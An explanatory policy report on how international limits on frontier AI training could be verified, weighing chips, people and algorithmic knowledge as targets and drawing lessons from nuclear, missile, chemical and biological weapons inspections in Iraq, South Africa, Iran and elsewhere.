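# Verifying limits on frontier AI training: monitoring hardware, people or algorithmic knowledge

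## What would a verified limit on frontier AI training have to check?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers have drafted several international agreements to limit how companies and governments train such models, because they fear that stronger ones could help people build weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control. Each government that signed would want to verify that the others were complying, which means gathering enough evidence to judge whether they were following the agreed rules. Without verification there may be no agreement at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a side that limited itself alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), states held back from the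 Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until negotiators worked out how to verify compliance.

Inspectors have to pick something specific to observe and count, because they cannot observe "AI development" directly. For frontier AI, the candidates are computing hardware, skilled people, and knowledge of how to train models efficiently. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of how developers make a model and a precise definition of what the agreement forbids.

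### The inputs to a frontier model

A model has three technical inputs. Data is the text, images and other material from which the model learns. Algorithms are the procedures, written as code, that determine the model's structure and how it learns. Compute is the computing power that runs them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe human skill as underlying all three. As an example of how much skill can matter, they cite the researchers who invented the network design used in today's language models, who had about as much data and compute as others before them but developed a better method.

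During training, a computer works through data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Later rounds of training sharpen particular skills and behaviour. A training run is the computation that creates or substantially improves a model. Leaked figures cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer or a piece of software. OpenAI does this for around a billion people, and its compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The same kinds of chip can be used for both training and inference, so the presence of chips is weak evidence of training.

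Developers state the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. According to Transformer, a standard laptop would need 30 million years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act already attaches duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*), which would take the same laptop 300,000 years.

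H100-equivalents instead measure how much computing capacity a developer has. One unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, up from 103,000 two years earlier.

Simple arithmetic connects the two units:

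total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × seconds × share of the on-paper speed that the chips achieve

At a third of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 175 days, and 2,000 would take about two years and five months. An inspector who has counted the chips therefore knows how quickly a developer could break a limit on total FLOP. To tell whether the developer has broken it, the inspector also needs to know what the chips were doing and for how long.

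### Four restrictions and what would violate them

The mildest restriction is a duty to give notice. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a version in which a developer tells its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute supplier confirms the notice before granting access. Large training runs stay legal. A developer violates the rule by failing to report a run above the threshold or by reporting it falsely, for instance by understating its size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) favours this modest use of a FLOP figure, as a trigger for closer scrutiny such as model tests. A badly placed threshold then causes unnecessary paperwork or lets a model escape scrutiny, but it does not by itself prohibit anyone from building a model.

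A cap on the size of training runs forbids every run above it, declared or not, whereas a notice rule only requires developers to report such runs. Developers can split a run to evade the cap. Harack and colleagues consider a large project divided into a thousand small workloads in different data centres. Each looks harmless on paper, so an inspector has to establish that they belong to one model and together exceed the cap. A cap is also only a proxy for what governments want to prevent, which is dangerous AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that the rule would ideally ban such development directly, but that nobody understands the dangers well enough to write that rule. It proposes checking instead that chips are not being used for large training runs.

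How well the stand-in works depends on what it measures. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a shared limit on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with figures that appear in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on an index of capability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Total FLOP has a related weakness. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have restricted most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, because they took less than that to train.

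A limit can regulate timing by requiring developers to wait. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed US legislation that would bar a developer from using a much more capable new model to help build the next ones for the first 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the proposal would let an agency extend the wait and would exempt safety work.

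An engineer could violate the waiting period without training anything, by asking the new model on day 30 to improve the code that will train its successor. That request is inference, on chips that may lawfully be serving customers at the same moment, and only its purpose makes it a breach. The exemption for safety research makes breaches harder to identify, since a request to study a model's behaviour for safety reasons may look much like a request to improve the model. A wait can also apply to development, so that no one starts training a stronger model before a given date. A breach of that rule is a training run that begins early, which is closer to what inspectors of a cap would already be looking for.

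The widest restriction is a halt that also covers research. It forbids large training runs and restricted research, meaning work that the agreement bans or places under monitoring because it advances frontier AI or weakens verification. The argument for including research is that better algorithms let the same compute produce a more capable model, so a limit on compute alone loosens over time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing development as both infeasible and undesirable. A violation may be as small as testing a new training method on a few chips, or may involve no large computation at all, only several people working out an idea and passing it on. Research can also use a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs.

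Harack and colleagues leave aside agreements that concern only beliefs or intentions, because an outsider cannot observe these. A notice requirement and a cap clearly avoid this problem. A wait on use and a ban on research avoid it less clearly, because although both forbid acts that an outsider could observe, an inspector often needs to know the purpose of an act before calling it a breach.

### Declared and undeclared activity

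Whatever the rule, inspectors have to check that what a party has reported about its sites, chips, projects or people is true, and find what it has hidden. The search for hidden activity starts inside the declared sites, because a company can list a building correctly and still run an unreported job in it. Baker and colleagues divide this search into showing that known data centres have accounted for all their use, and showing that no one has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

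Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the hardware problem similarly. Verifiers must ensure that monitored facilities follow the rules, ensure that new chips go only to monitored facilities, and find the existing chips that nobody declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because a small facility looks like an ordinary building and there are very many of those. They count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house 15% of them, but it searched only public sources and only for large sites, so inspectors with legal powers should do better. Ownership is easier to trace, and Epoch AI could name the company that owned each of 15.7 million chips.

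Why should it be so much harder to show that something does not exist? A state that wants to prove it has a capability can demonstrate it. A state that wants to prove it has no secret data centre can open one building after another, and each empty building leaves all the rest. What a fruitless search is worth depends on how likely it was to succeed. Say a government puts the chance that its rival has a hidden site at *p*, and a search would find such a site, if there is one, with probability *d*. After the search finds nothing, the chance that the site exists is

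*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suspicion of a violation should fall when a search finds nothing, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to detect one. If the initial suspicion was 20%, it falls to 11% after a search with a 50% chance of detection, and to about 2% after one with a 90% chance. It never reaches zero, and a search that was unlikely to find anything barely changes it. Governments have signed treaties despite this remaining uncertainty. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US secretary of state, who told senators in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but still recommended the missile treaty they were considering.

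They describe three ways inspectors cope. First, inspectors work from declarations, which are limited in number and contain specific claims that a visit can contradict. Second, inspectors and national intelligence agencies look for omissions and inconsistencies in those declarations, which also makes filing a false one riskier. Third, when a necessary input exists in a known and finite quantity, the more of it inspectors can trace to permitted uses, the less remains for forbidden ones.

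Subtracting the chips inspectors have accounted for from the total is a powerful check, but its value depends on the number of chips left over rather than the percentage covered. If inspectors accounted for 99% of 20.2 million chips, about 202,000 would still be missing, roughly eight times as many as GPT-4's training used. The method also assumes the total is correct. Secret production would make it too low, although a country that puts its money and best engineers into known factories has less of both for hidden ones.

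### Five tests for a target

Sastry et al. and the UN Scientific Advisory Board both list properties that make compute attractive to regulators, such as that outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny it to others. Both lists are arguments for hardware, so a fair comparison with people or knowledge requires turning the properties into questions that any target could fail. Four of the five tests below come from those lists, and the fifth comes from the worry that inspectors will learn more than they need.

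1. Is the target necessary for the violation?
2. Can inspectors see it?
3. Can they count it?
4. Can a violator copy it or replace it with something else?
5. How much else does observing it reveal?

A fermenter, for example, is a vessel in which breweries, vaccine makers and enzyme factories grow microbes under controlled conditions. A weapons programme could use one to grow a bacterial agent.

Whether breaking a rule requires something depends on what the rule bans. Stockpiling bacteria requires fairly large vessels, so monitoring fermenters makes sense under a ban on stockpiles. It works poorly under a ban on all work with the bacteria, because a researcher can grow a small amount in laboratory flasks.

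Inspectors inside a plant can easily spot a production fermenter, though in satellite images the building may look like any other factory. They can count the vessels, record the volume of each, and calculate the most that the plant could produce in a year. That figure applies whether the plant makes vaccines or weapons, so to learn which it made, inspectors need samples, production records or interviews with staff.

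A steel tank, unlike a file, can't be copied, and a buyer who loses one has to replace it. But a violator might use a brewery's existing vessels, or several small vessels in place of a large one, and monitoring only large new fermenters would miss both.

The fifth test is the difficult one for an honest owner. A sample that rules out a weapon can also reveal a company's microbial strain, and the production records may contain the recipe the company depends on. Harack and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification procedure. They say defensive and offensive work are so alike that effective inspection would require gathering information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets.

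## What did past inspections of weapons sites and materials catch, and what did they miss?

Governments learned much of what they know about checking a state's declarations, and about searching for what it left out, from nuclear weapons inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries that have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its system of accounting and inspection is called safeguards. Inspectors focus on nuclear material because a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to a few percent for power stations, or to about 90% for bombs. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a chemical plant has to extract it.

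### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sets out the routine. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind, a state declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, ore mills and certain waste sites. The operators keep accounts of the material, and inspectors visit to compare the accounts with what is there. For each accounting period they work out

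material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero. It rarely is in a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks in the pipes. A thief can hide a small theft within that discrepancy. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists other ways to conceal missing material, such as overstating what left the plant, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant during the inspection.

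Inspectors count containers, weigh them, point radiation detectors at them and send samples to a laboratory. Quick, rough measurements of many containers are enough to expose someone who emptied a few. Someone who took a little from each of many containers is harder to catch, so inspectors also make precise measurements on a random sample. If a state has tampered with a fraction *f* of a large stock and inspectors test *n* containers, they find at least one bad container with probability

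1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the containers are bad, inspectors who test 45 have a 90% chance of finding at least one bad one, and testing 59 raises the chance to 95%. The IAEA aims for 90% to 95% with the most sensitive material, according to Baker. Inspectors also use seals and cameras so they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened a container, and a camera records who went near it. Inspectors also compare the building with the plans the state filed, looking for rooms or pipes that should not be there.

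A loss matters once it approaches what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might make one bomb, allowing for material wasted in manufacturing. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics say a bomb could take between an eighth and half as much.

How often inspectors should visit depends on breakout time, the time between a decision to break an agreement and possession of what it forbids. The IAEA estimates one part of this, the time needed to turn material into metal bomb components. It is seven to ten days if the state starts with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months if the material is inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20%. Inspections are usually one, three and twelve months apart, respectively. A state that took metal the day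 after a monthly visit could therefore finish the components before the next one. Cameras and randomly timed visits partly make up for this.

When a state's accounts of its nuclear material do not balance, the IAEA asks for an explanation, measures again and, if still not satisfied, can report the state to the UN Security Council. In principle, it can do this because it cannot verify the accounts, without proving that anyone stole material. Baker puts the IAEA's whole verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million.

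### Iraq's undeclared programme

Before 1991, the IAEA learned about Iraq from twice-yearly visits to the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre, according to Thome (1992), who served on the team the agency later sent in. Those visits found nothing wrong. Douglas Hogg, a British foreign office minister, told parliament in November 1991 that the inspection reports had shown no significant diversion of material, but that Iraq had still evaded safeguards (Hansard, 1991). Both statements were true, because Iraq had left the counted material alone and built a second, complete chain of plants near the declared one to make bomb material (Pursuit, *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections*, 2022).

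Iraq did some of the secret work inside Tuwaitha itself, in buildings it had not declared. Baute (2004), who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that the programme ran for a decade without detection. Baute attributes the mistake to governments in general, which had assumed that a country that signed the treaty would keep its word, so checking what it declared would be enough.

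After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors access to any place, person or document in Iraq. Iraq at first declared only the material the IAEA already knew about. When inspectors tracked down equipment for enriching uranium with magnets, guards kept them out of the military camps that held it. The inspectors then photographed a convoy leaving by a back entrance while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Surprise visits and laboratory analysis of dust wiped from surfaces helped inspectors uncover the broad extent of Iraq's nuclear programme well before 1995, when the defection of Hussein Kamel, the general who had run it, led Iraq to make a fuller declaration.

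That declaration also revealed that, after invading Kuwait, Iraq had started a crash programme to take highly enriched uranium out of its inspected reactor fuel and turn it into metal by April 1991. Coalition bombing stopped the work. The IAEA called the plan a "readily detectable" violation. It was, but inspectors might have detected it too late, because they came every six months and the agency itself estimated that converting used fuel takes one to three months.

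The Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional supplement to a safeguards agreement, was the main legal fix. A state that accepts it must also report ordinary buildings on its nuclear sites, uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter those places at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, can take samples anywhere else in the country. Baute believes that such powers would have prevented most of the hidden work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, because the secret buildings there stood on a site that inspectors already visited. The powers would help less with a secret plant in the desert, because somebody would have to suspect it before inspectors knew where to look.

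Suspicion of an undeclared site usually comes from spies and satellites. Baker examined four countries where the IAEA investigated facilities that turned out to be undeclared. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from national intelligence agencies were the main or only reason it investigated. In Iraq, it was using special powers granted by the Security Council. The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not find the site first in any of the four countries. But hardly any of these cases fell under an Additional Protocol, so they are a poor test of what the protocol's newer reporting duties can reveal.

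Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements also had the protocol in force. For 75 of those 137, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material, declared or not, was in peaceful use. For another 61, it concluded this only about the material they had declared.

### Reconstructing South Africa's past production

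Inspectors in South Africa had to work out how much nuclear material the country had produced before they began counting. Inspectors would face the same problem under any late agreement on AI. South Africa signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991 and handed over an inventory, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the inventory was complete.

The team relied on the fact that enrichment sorts uranium-235 without creating any. All the uranium-235 that enters a plant must leave in the enriched product or the depleted waste, or stay in the equipment. Secret production would leave the books out of balance unless the state had falsified the other entries to match. The inspectors compared registers of feed and product with records of which parts of the plant had been running and, from 1980 onwards, with its electricity consumption. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities*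 (1992) reported that these records were consistent with one another over fifteen years, but that there was an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium-235 balance. The discrepancy probably arose because managers had never measured the depleted waste carefully, as it was worth so little.

After four more visits and a review of many thousands of records, the team had largely cleared this up for the plant that made bomb-grade uranium. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) judges the declared amount to be consistent with both the uranium that went in and what the plant could make. The inspectors were lucky that South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, because safeguards agreements only require operators to keep records for five years.

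The IAEA's inspections did not reveal that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out that neither the 1991 inventory nor the IAEA's 1992 report mentioned a weapons programme. South Africa had made six devices and the core of a seventh, then melted down the uranium and returned it to the civilian nuclear corporation ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect. In 1992 the inspectors visited Vastrap, the desert site where engineers had completed two nuclear test shafts in 1976 and 1977. They saw a corrugated metal building, which their hosts described as an air force store and workshop, took samples, and reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. That was correct, but they missed that the site had been prepared for a nuclear test. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed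 the programme in March 1993.

The inspectors got the quantity of material right without learning what the material had been for. Even establishing the quantity depended on the South African government wanting them to succeed. It opened every site they asked to see. Where it had kept no records, as with the natural and depleted uranium in its experimental devices, the inspectors had to rely on what it told them.

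### How much doubt governments will accept

In 2002, Iraq could not offer records like South Africa's. In the summer of 1991 it had destroyed weapons equipment and documents with no inspectors watching, which Baute calls its most damaging act of concealment. Inspectors later dug in the desert for the remains. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed or destroyed nearly everything of use to a nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors left in December 1998, and for the next four years the agency did little more in Iraq than check some sealed uranium once a year, according to an IAEA account reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

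When the inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they had an updated list of sites, equipment and people. By 7 March 2003 the nuclear team had made 247 inspections at 147 sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and asked for more time to finish. A separate UN team had found no significant chemical or biological stocks either, but it could not establish what had happened to the weapons Iraq claimed to have destroyed in 1991. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. The American-led search that followed found no such stocks, and nothing that contradicted the IAEA's findings.

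The formula for a fruitless search helps explain why the inspections persuaded few doubters. A government that was 90% sure Iraq had hidden weapons, and gave inspectors a 50% chance of finding them, should still have been 82% sure after they found nothing. If it gave inspectors only a 10% chance because it thought Iraq was good at hiding things, it should have been 89% sure. Many more searches could have lowered that confidence further, but only if the government was willing to wait and believed each search had a fair chance of success.

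Instruments cannot determine how low suspicion must fall before a government will sign a treaty or stop short of war, as the test-ban talks of 1963 showed. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. A commentary in War on the Rocks stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and the Soviet side also had to weigh the risk that inspectors would spy.

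A hypothetical example shows how little the two positions differed. Suppose a year brought 50 ambiguous tremors, one of them was a bomb, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three visits would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven a 14% chance. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors and do better, but neither quota would have made detection nearly certain. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty that governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

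### Losing track of declared material in Iran

Iran's case shows that material a state has declared can become almost as uncertain as an undeclared stock. Inspectors were in Iran's nuclear facilities almost daily until June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to explain undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian outlet's text of the IAEA's latest report, gives this order of events.

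Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, agreed to new inspection procedures in September and cancelled them in November. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the IAEA had by then "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites, meaning there was a gap in its record of measurements, seals and camera footage. Inspectors who return will have to find and measure all the material again. If some is missing, they may not be able to tell whether bombs buried it or someone took it away.

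The IAEA has lost sight of 440.9 kg of Iranian uranium enriched to 60%. This stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities, which fits the estimate by Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, that Iran could make up to ten bombs from it. The agency has also lost sight of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

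A second war, which began in February 2026, has made matters worse. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors got into the Bushehr power station that month but into no other facility. On 13 November Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that declared material had been diverted, though he was not accusing Iran of diverting it.

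Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, but no inspector has seen it. The IAEA planned a first visit for 13 June, the day the bombing started. *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan* (Murphy and Götz, 2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, what state it is in or whether it holds nuclear material. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes.

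### Counting missiles at the factory gate

Missiles are easier to count than uranium because they are discrete objects, whereas small amounts of uranium can be lost in pipes. The first American–Soviet limits, in 1972, relied entirely on national technical means, which are a state's own tools for watching another from outside, such as satellites. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections for fear of espionage.

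The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 of them. Each country told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors went to check, mostly by counting and measuring. To catch new production, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. They watched the exits around the clock and checked anything large enough to hold a banned missile by eye and with weight sensors and tape measures. To keep missiles from leaving by other routes, the rules forbade open underground passages from a plant and required advance notice of incoming helicopters and cranes.

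START I, signed in 1991, applied these methods to long-range weapons. Baker lists several of its rules that made cheating harder to hide. Each type of missile had to look different from the others, some weapons carried unique identifiers, and neither side could scramble the data that missiles broadcast on test flights, with a few exceptions each year. New START, signed in 2010, dropped permanent monitoring at factory gates, reportedly because it cost a lot and found little. Inspectors instead counted the warheads on individual missiles. Under all three treaties, inspectors visited only declared sites, a fixed number of times a year, and the parties relied on satellites and spies to find secret ones.

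The one serious allegation of secret cheating under these treaties came in 2014, when the United States accused Russia of developing a ground-launched missile that the INF Treaty banned. Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, later explained that Russia had disguised the missile by splitting its tests. Engineers first tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. They then tested it from a mobile launcher at a range below 500 km. Each test looked lawful, so American intelligence had to connect them to see that the same missile could fly long distances and be launched from a mobile launcher.

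Baker tentatively considers this a success for verification. The accusation came about five years after development began, but Russia needed roughly two more years to finish testing, and five years after the accusation it had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. However, it was intelligence that detected the missile. INF inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so inspectors had no chance to find it. Detection did not restore compliance, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

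New START also lost its inspections. Both sides suspended visits at the start of the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed them. Russia then suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. That left each side monitoring the other with only its own satellites, radar and spies, as in 1972. Satellites can still be used to count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, which inspectors used to check in person.

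### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requested

The chemical industry uses many of the same substances and equipment as a weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore requires members to declare plants that make or use certain chemicals, as well as their weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects these plants. Its inspectors also verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, ending with that of the United States in 2023.

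The convention has a stronger tool for undeclared sites than anything in the nuclear treaties. A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any place in the other's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the visit. No member has ever demanded one. The accuser would look foolish if it was wrong, might expose an intelligence source if it was right, and could expect a demand in return either way.

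Syria would have been an obvious case for a formal challenge. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration, and Syria repeatedly amended it without filling them. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. When that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW still could not call the declaration complete. Inspectors had known about the gaps for a decade, but other members preferred questions and reports to a formal challenge.

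### How much the record proves

In a review of nuclear verification that does not cover chemical weapons, Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely adopted system of each kind. These systems are safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections under INF, START I and New START, and the worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests. The failures occurred in weaker, earlier systems. Safeguards without the protocol missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea.

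Even the weaker system did its intended job well. In about fifty years of inspections across dozens of countries, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a safeguarded facility. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never did. In 1992 inspectors in North Korea worked out that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the treaty, but none got one while still a member. North Korea got one after it announced its withdrawal. Counting material seems to have worked well enough that countries that cheated did so in places where nobody was counting it.

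The claim about the strongest systems rests on very few cases. Only one country, Iran, is known to have pursued a weapons capability while applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors found traces of undeclared uranium at three sites there, at least some of which they visited after tips from other governments. The missile treaties add one more case, the Russian violation. The sensor network detected all six of North Korea's tests, but North Korea had not signed the test ban and announced the tests itself. Excluding those tests, there are two known attempts at serious secret cheating, and both were detected. Systems that caught only half of all violations would still catch both one time in four.

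The small number of attempts could mean that the systems deter cheating, and Baker counts it as some evidence that states believed they would be caught. It could also mean that few governments wanted to cheat. The record alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Baker's 2023 review also counts only violations that inspectors missed. Since then, the problem has been that inspectors lack access. The IAEA has not overlooked anything in Iran that it was in a position to see, but it says openly that it cannot see what it needs to. American inspectors cannot look for extra Russian warheads because they are not in Russia. A government that wants to know whether a rival is complying is no better off when inspectors lack access than when they miss a violation.

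Baker gives two reasons to think that few violations remain undiscovered. First, governments build nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, and a secret bomb provides neither, so most governments that succeed let it be known. Second, changes of government bring old programmes to light. These are fair arguments about finished bombs, although Israel and South Africa, two of the ten countries that acquired them, were slow to say so. The arguments are weaker for programmes that stopped halfway, and weaker still for any violation that is useful only while it stays secret.

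## What came of past attempts to monitor weapons scientists and their knowledge?

Biological weapons give inspectors far less to count than nuclear ones. Bacteria multiply, so someone with a single vial can grow thousands of litres. In 1991 the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. UNSCOM therefore had to rely heavily on purchase records and on what Iraqis would tell it, and it took four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological agents for use as weapons.

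### Growth media, interviews and a defector in Iraq

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme. That August it admitted to some military research, and it later claimed that the work had involved only ten people, who had written ten papers. Before the first inspectors arrived, Iraq had cleaned the production sites, removed the documents and prepared cover stories.

The main factory, Al Hakam, was a declared site that would supposedly make vaccines or animal feed. Inspectors visited in September 1991. The *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, lists what made them suspicious, including air-defence units around the perimeter, bunker-like buildings and a weak business case. But their samples tested negative, and they assumed that nobody would grow dangerous bacteria in a plant with so little protection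 against leaks. Iraq later explained that it had accepted the risk. Governments also sent the inspectors to a number of sites that their intelligence agencies suspected, but none turned out to belong to the programme, and they never mentioned Al Hakam.

Imports of growth medium, the nutrient mix on which laboratories raise bacteria, exposed Iraq's biological weapons work. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (10 April 1995) sets out the evidence. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year for diagnostic tests. In 1988 a state import agency bought nearly 39 tonnes, about two centuries' supply, of a product guaranteed for four or five years. It came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, but hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less because the medium soon spoils once opened. Inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said that the other 17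 had gone to hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the Gulf War, along with the paperwork. It claimed that none had gone to regions without riots. Iraq also produced delivery documents, then admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

The calculation resembles the IAEA's accounting for uranium, but nobody had been keeping accounts of growth medium. Inspectors could reconstruct those accounts because foreign companies had records that Iraq could not destroy. According to UNMOVIC, inspectors traced one supplier from the original packaging, and the supplier told them which types and quantities Iraq had bought.

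After reviewing all its evidence in autumn 1994, UNSCOM interviewed more than 50 Iraqis, according to FAS. The result was a firm assessment, quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry, that Iraq's biological declarations were "fundamentally wrong". By April 1995 UNSCOM was warning the Security Council of a high risk that Iraq had used some of the medium to make weapons agents.

Did inspectors or a defector expose the programme? Dick Cheney, the American vice-president, argued in August 2002 that defections had often taught more than inspections, and his example was Hussein Kamel. The dates in UNSCOM's October 1995 report only partly support him:

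- 1 July 1995: Iraq admitted producing large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons.
- 4 August: Iraq submitted a "full, final and complete" declaration that repeated the denial.
- 7 August: Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan.
- 17 August: Iraq withdrew the declaration and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.
- 20 August: An Iraqi general directed inspectors to a farm that he said was Kamel's. A locked chicken house there held over half a million pages of documents, mostly on the nuclear programme.
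- 22 August: UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, interviewed Kamel in Amman.

Iraq thus admitted production five weeks before the defection. Both evidence and bargaining contributed to that admission. Iraq hoped to see sanctions lifted, and in June UNSCOM (1995) reported an Iraqi offer to resolve the biological questions once the commission agreed that all other areas were closed. Iraq admitted the weapons themselves and two more production sites only after the defection. Inspectors had been visiting one of these sites, a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, since 1991 and had judged it legitimate. On those points, Cheney was right that inspections alone had failed.

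Even so, most of the new information came from the Iraqi government, which apparently wanted to speak before Kamel did. In UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, the record of the Amman interview, Kamel mostly confirmed what Ekeus put to him. For example, he said yes when asked whether there had been 25 biological warheads. He denied that there had been a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel, though Iraq had just admitted to it. He also said that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons. The searches after 2003 supported this claim, but inspectors could not confirm it in 1995.

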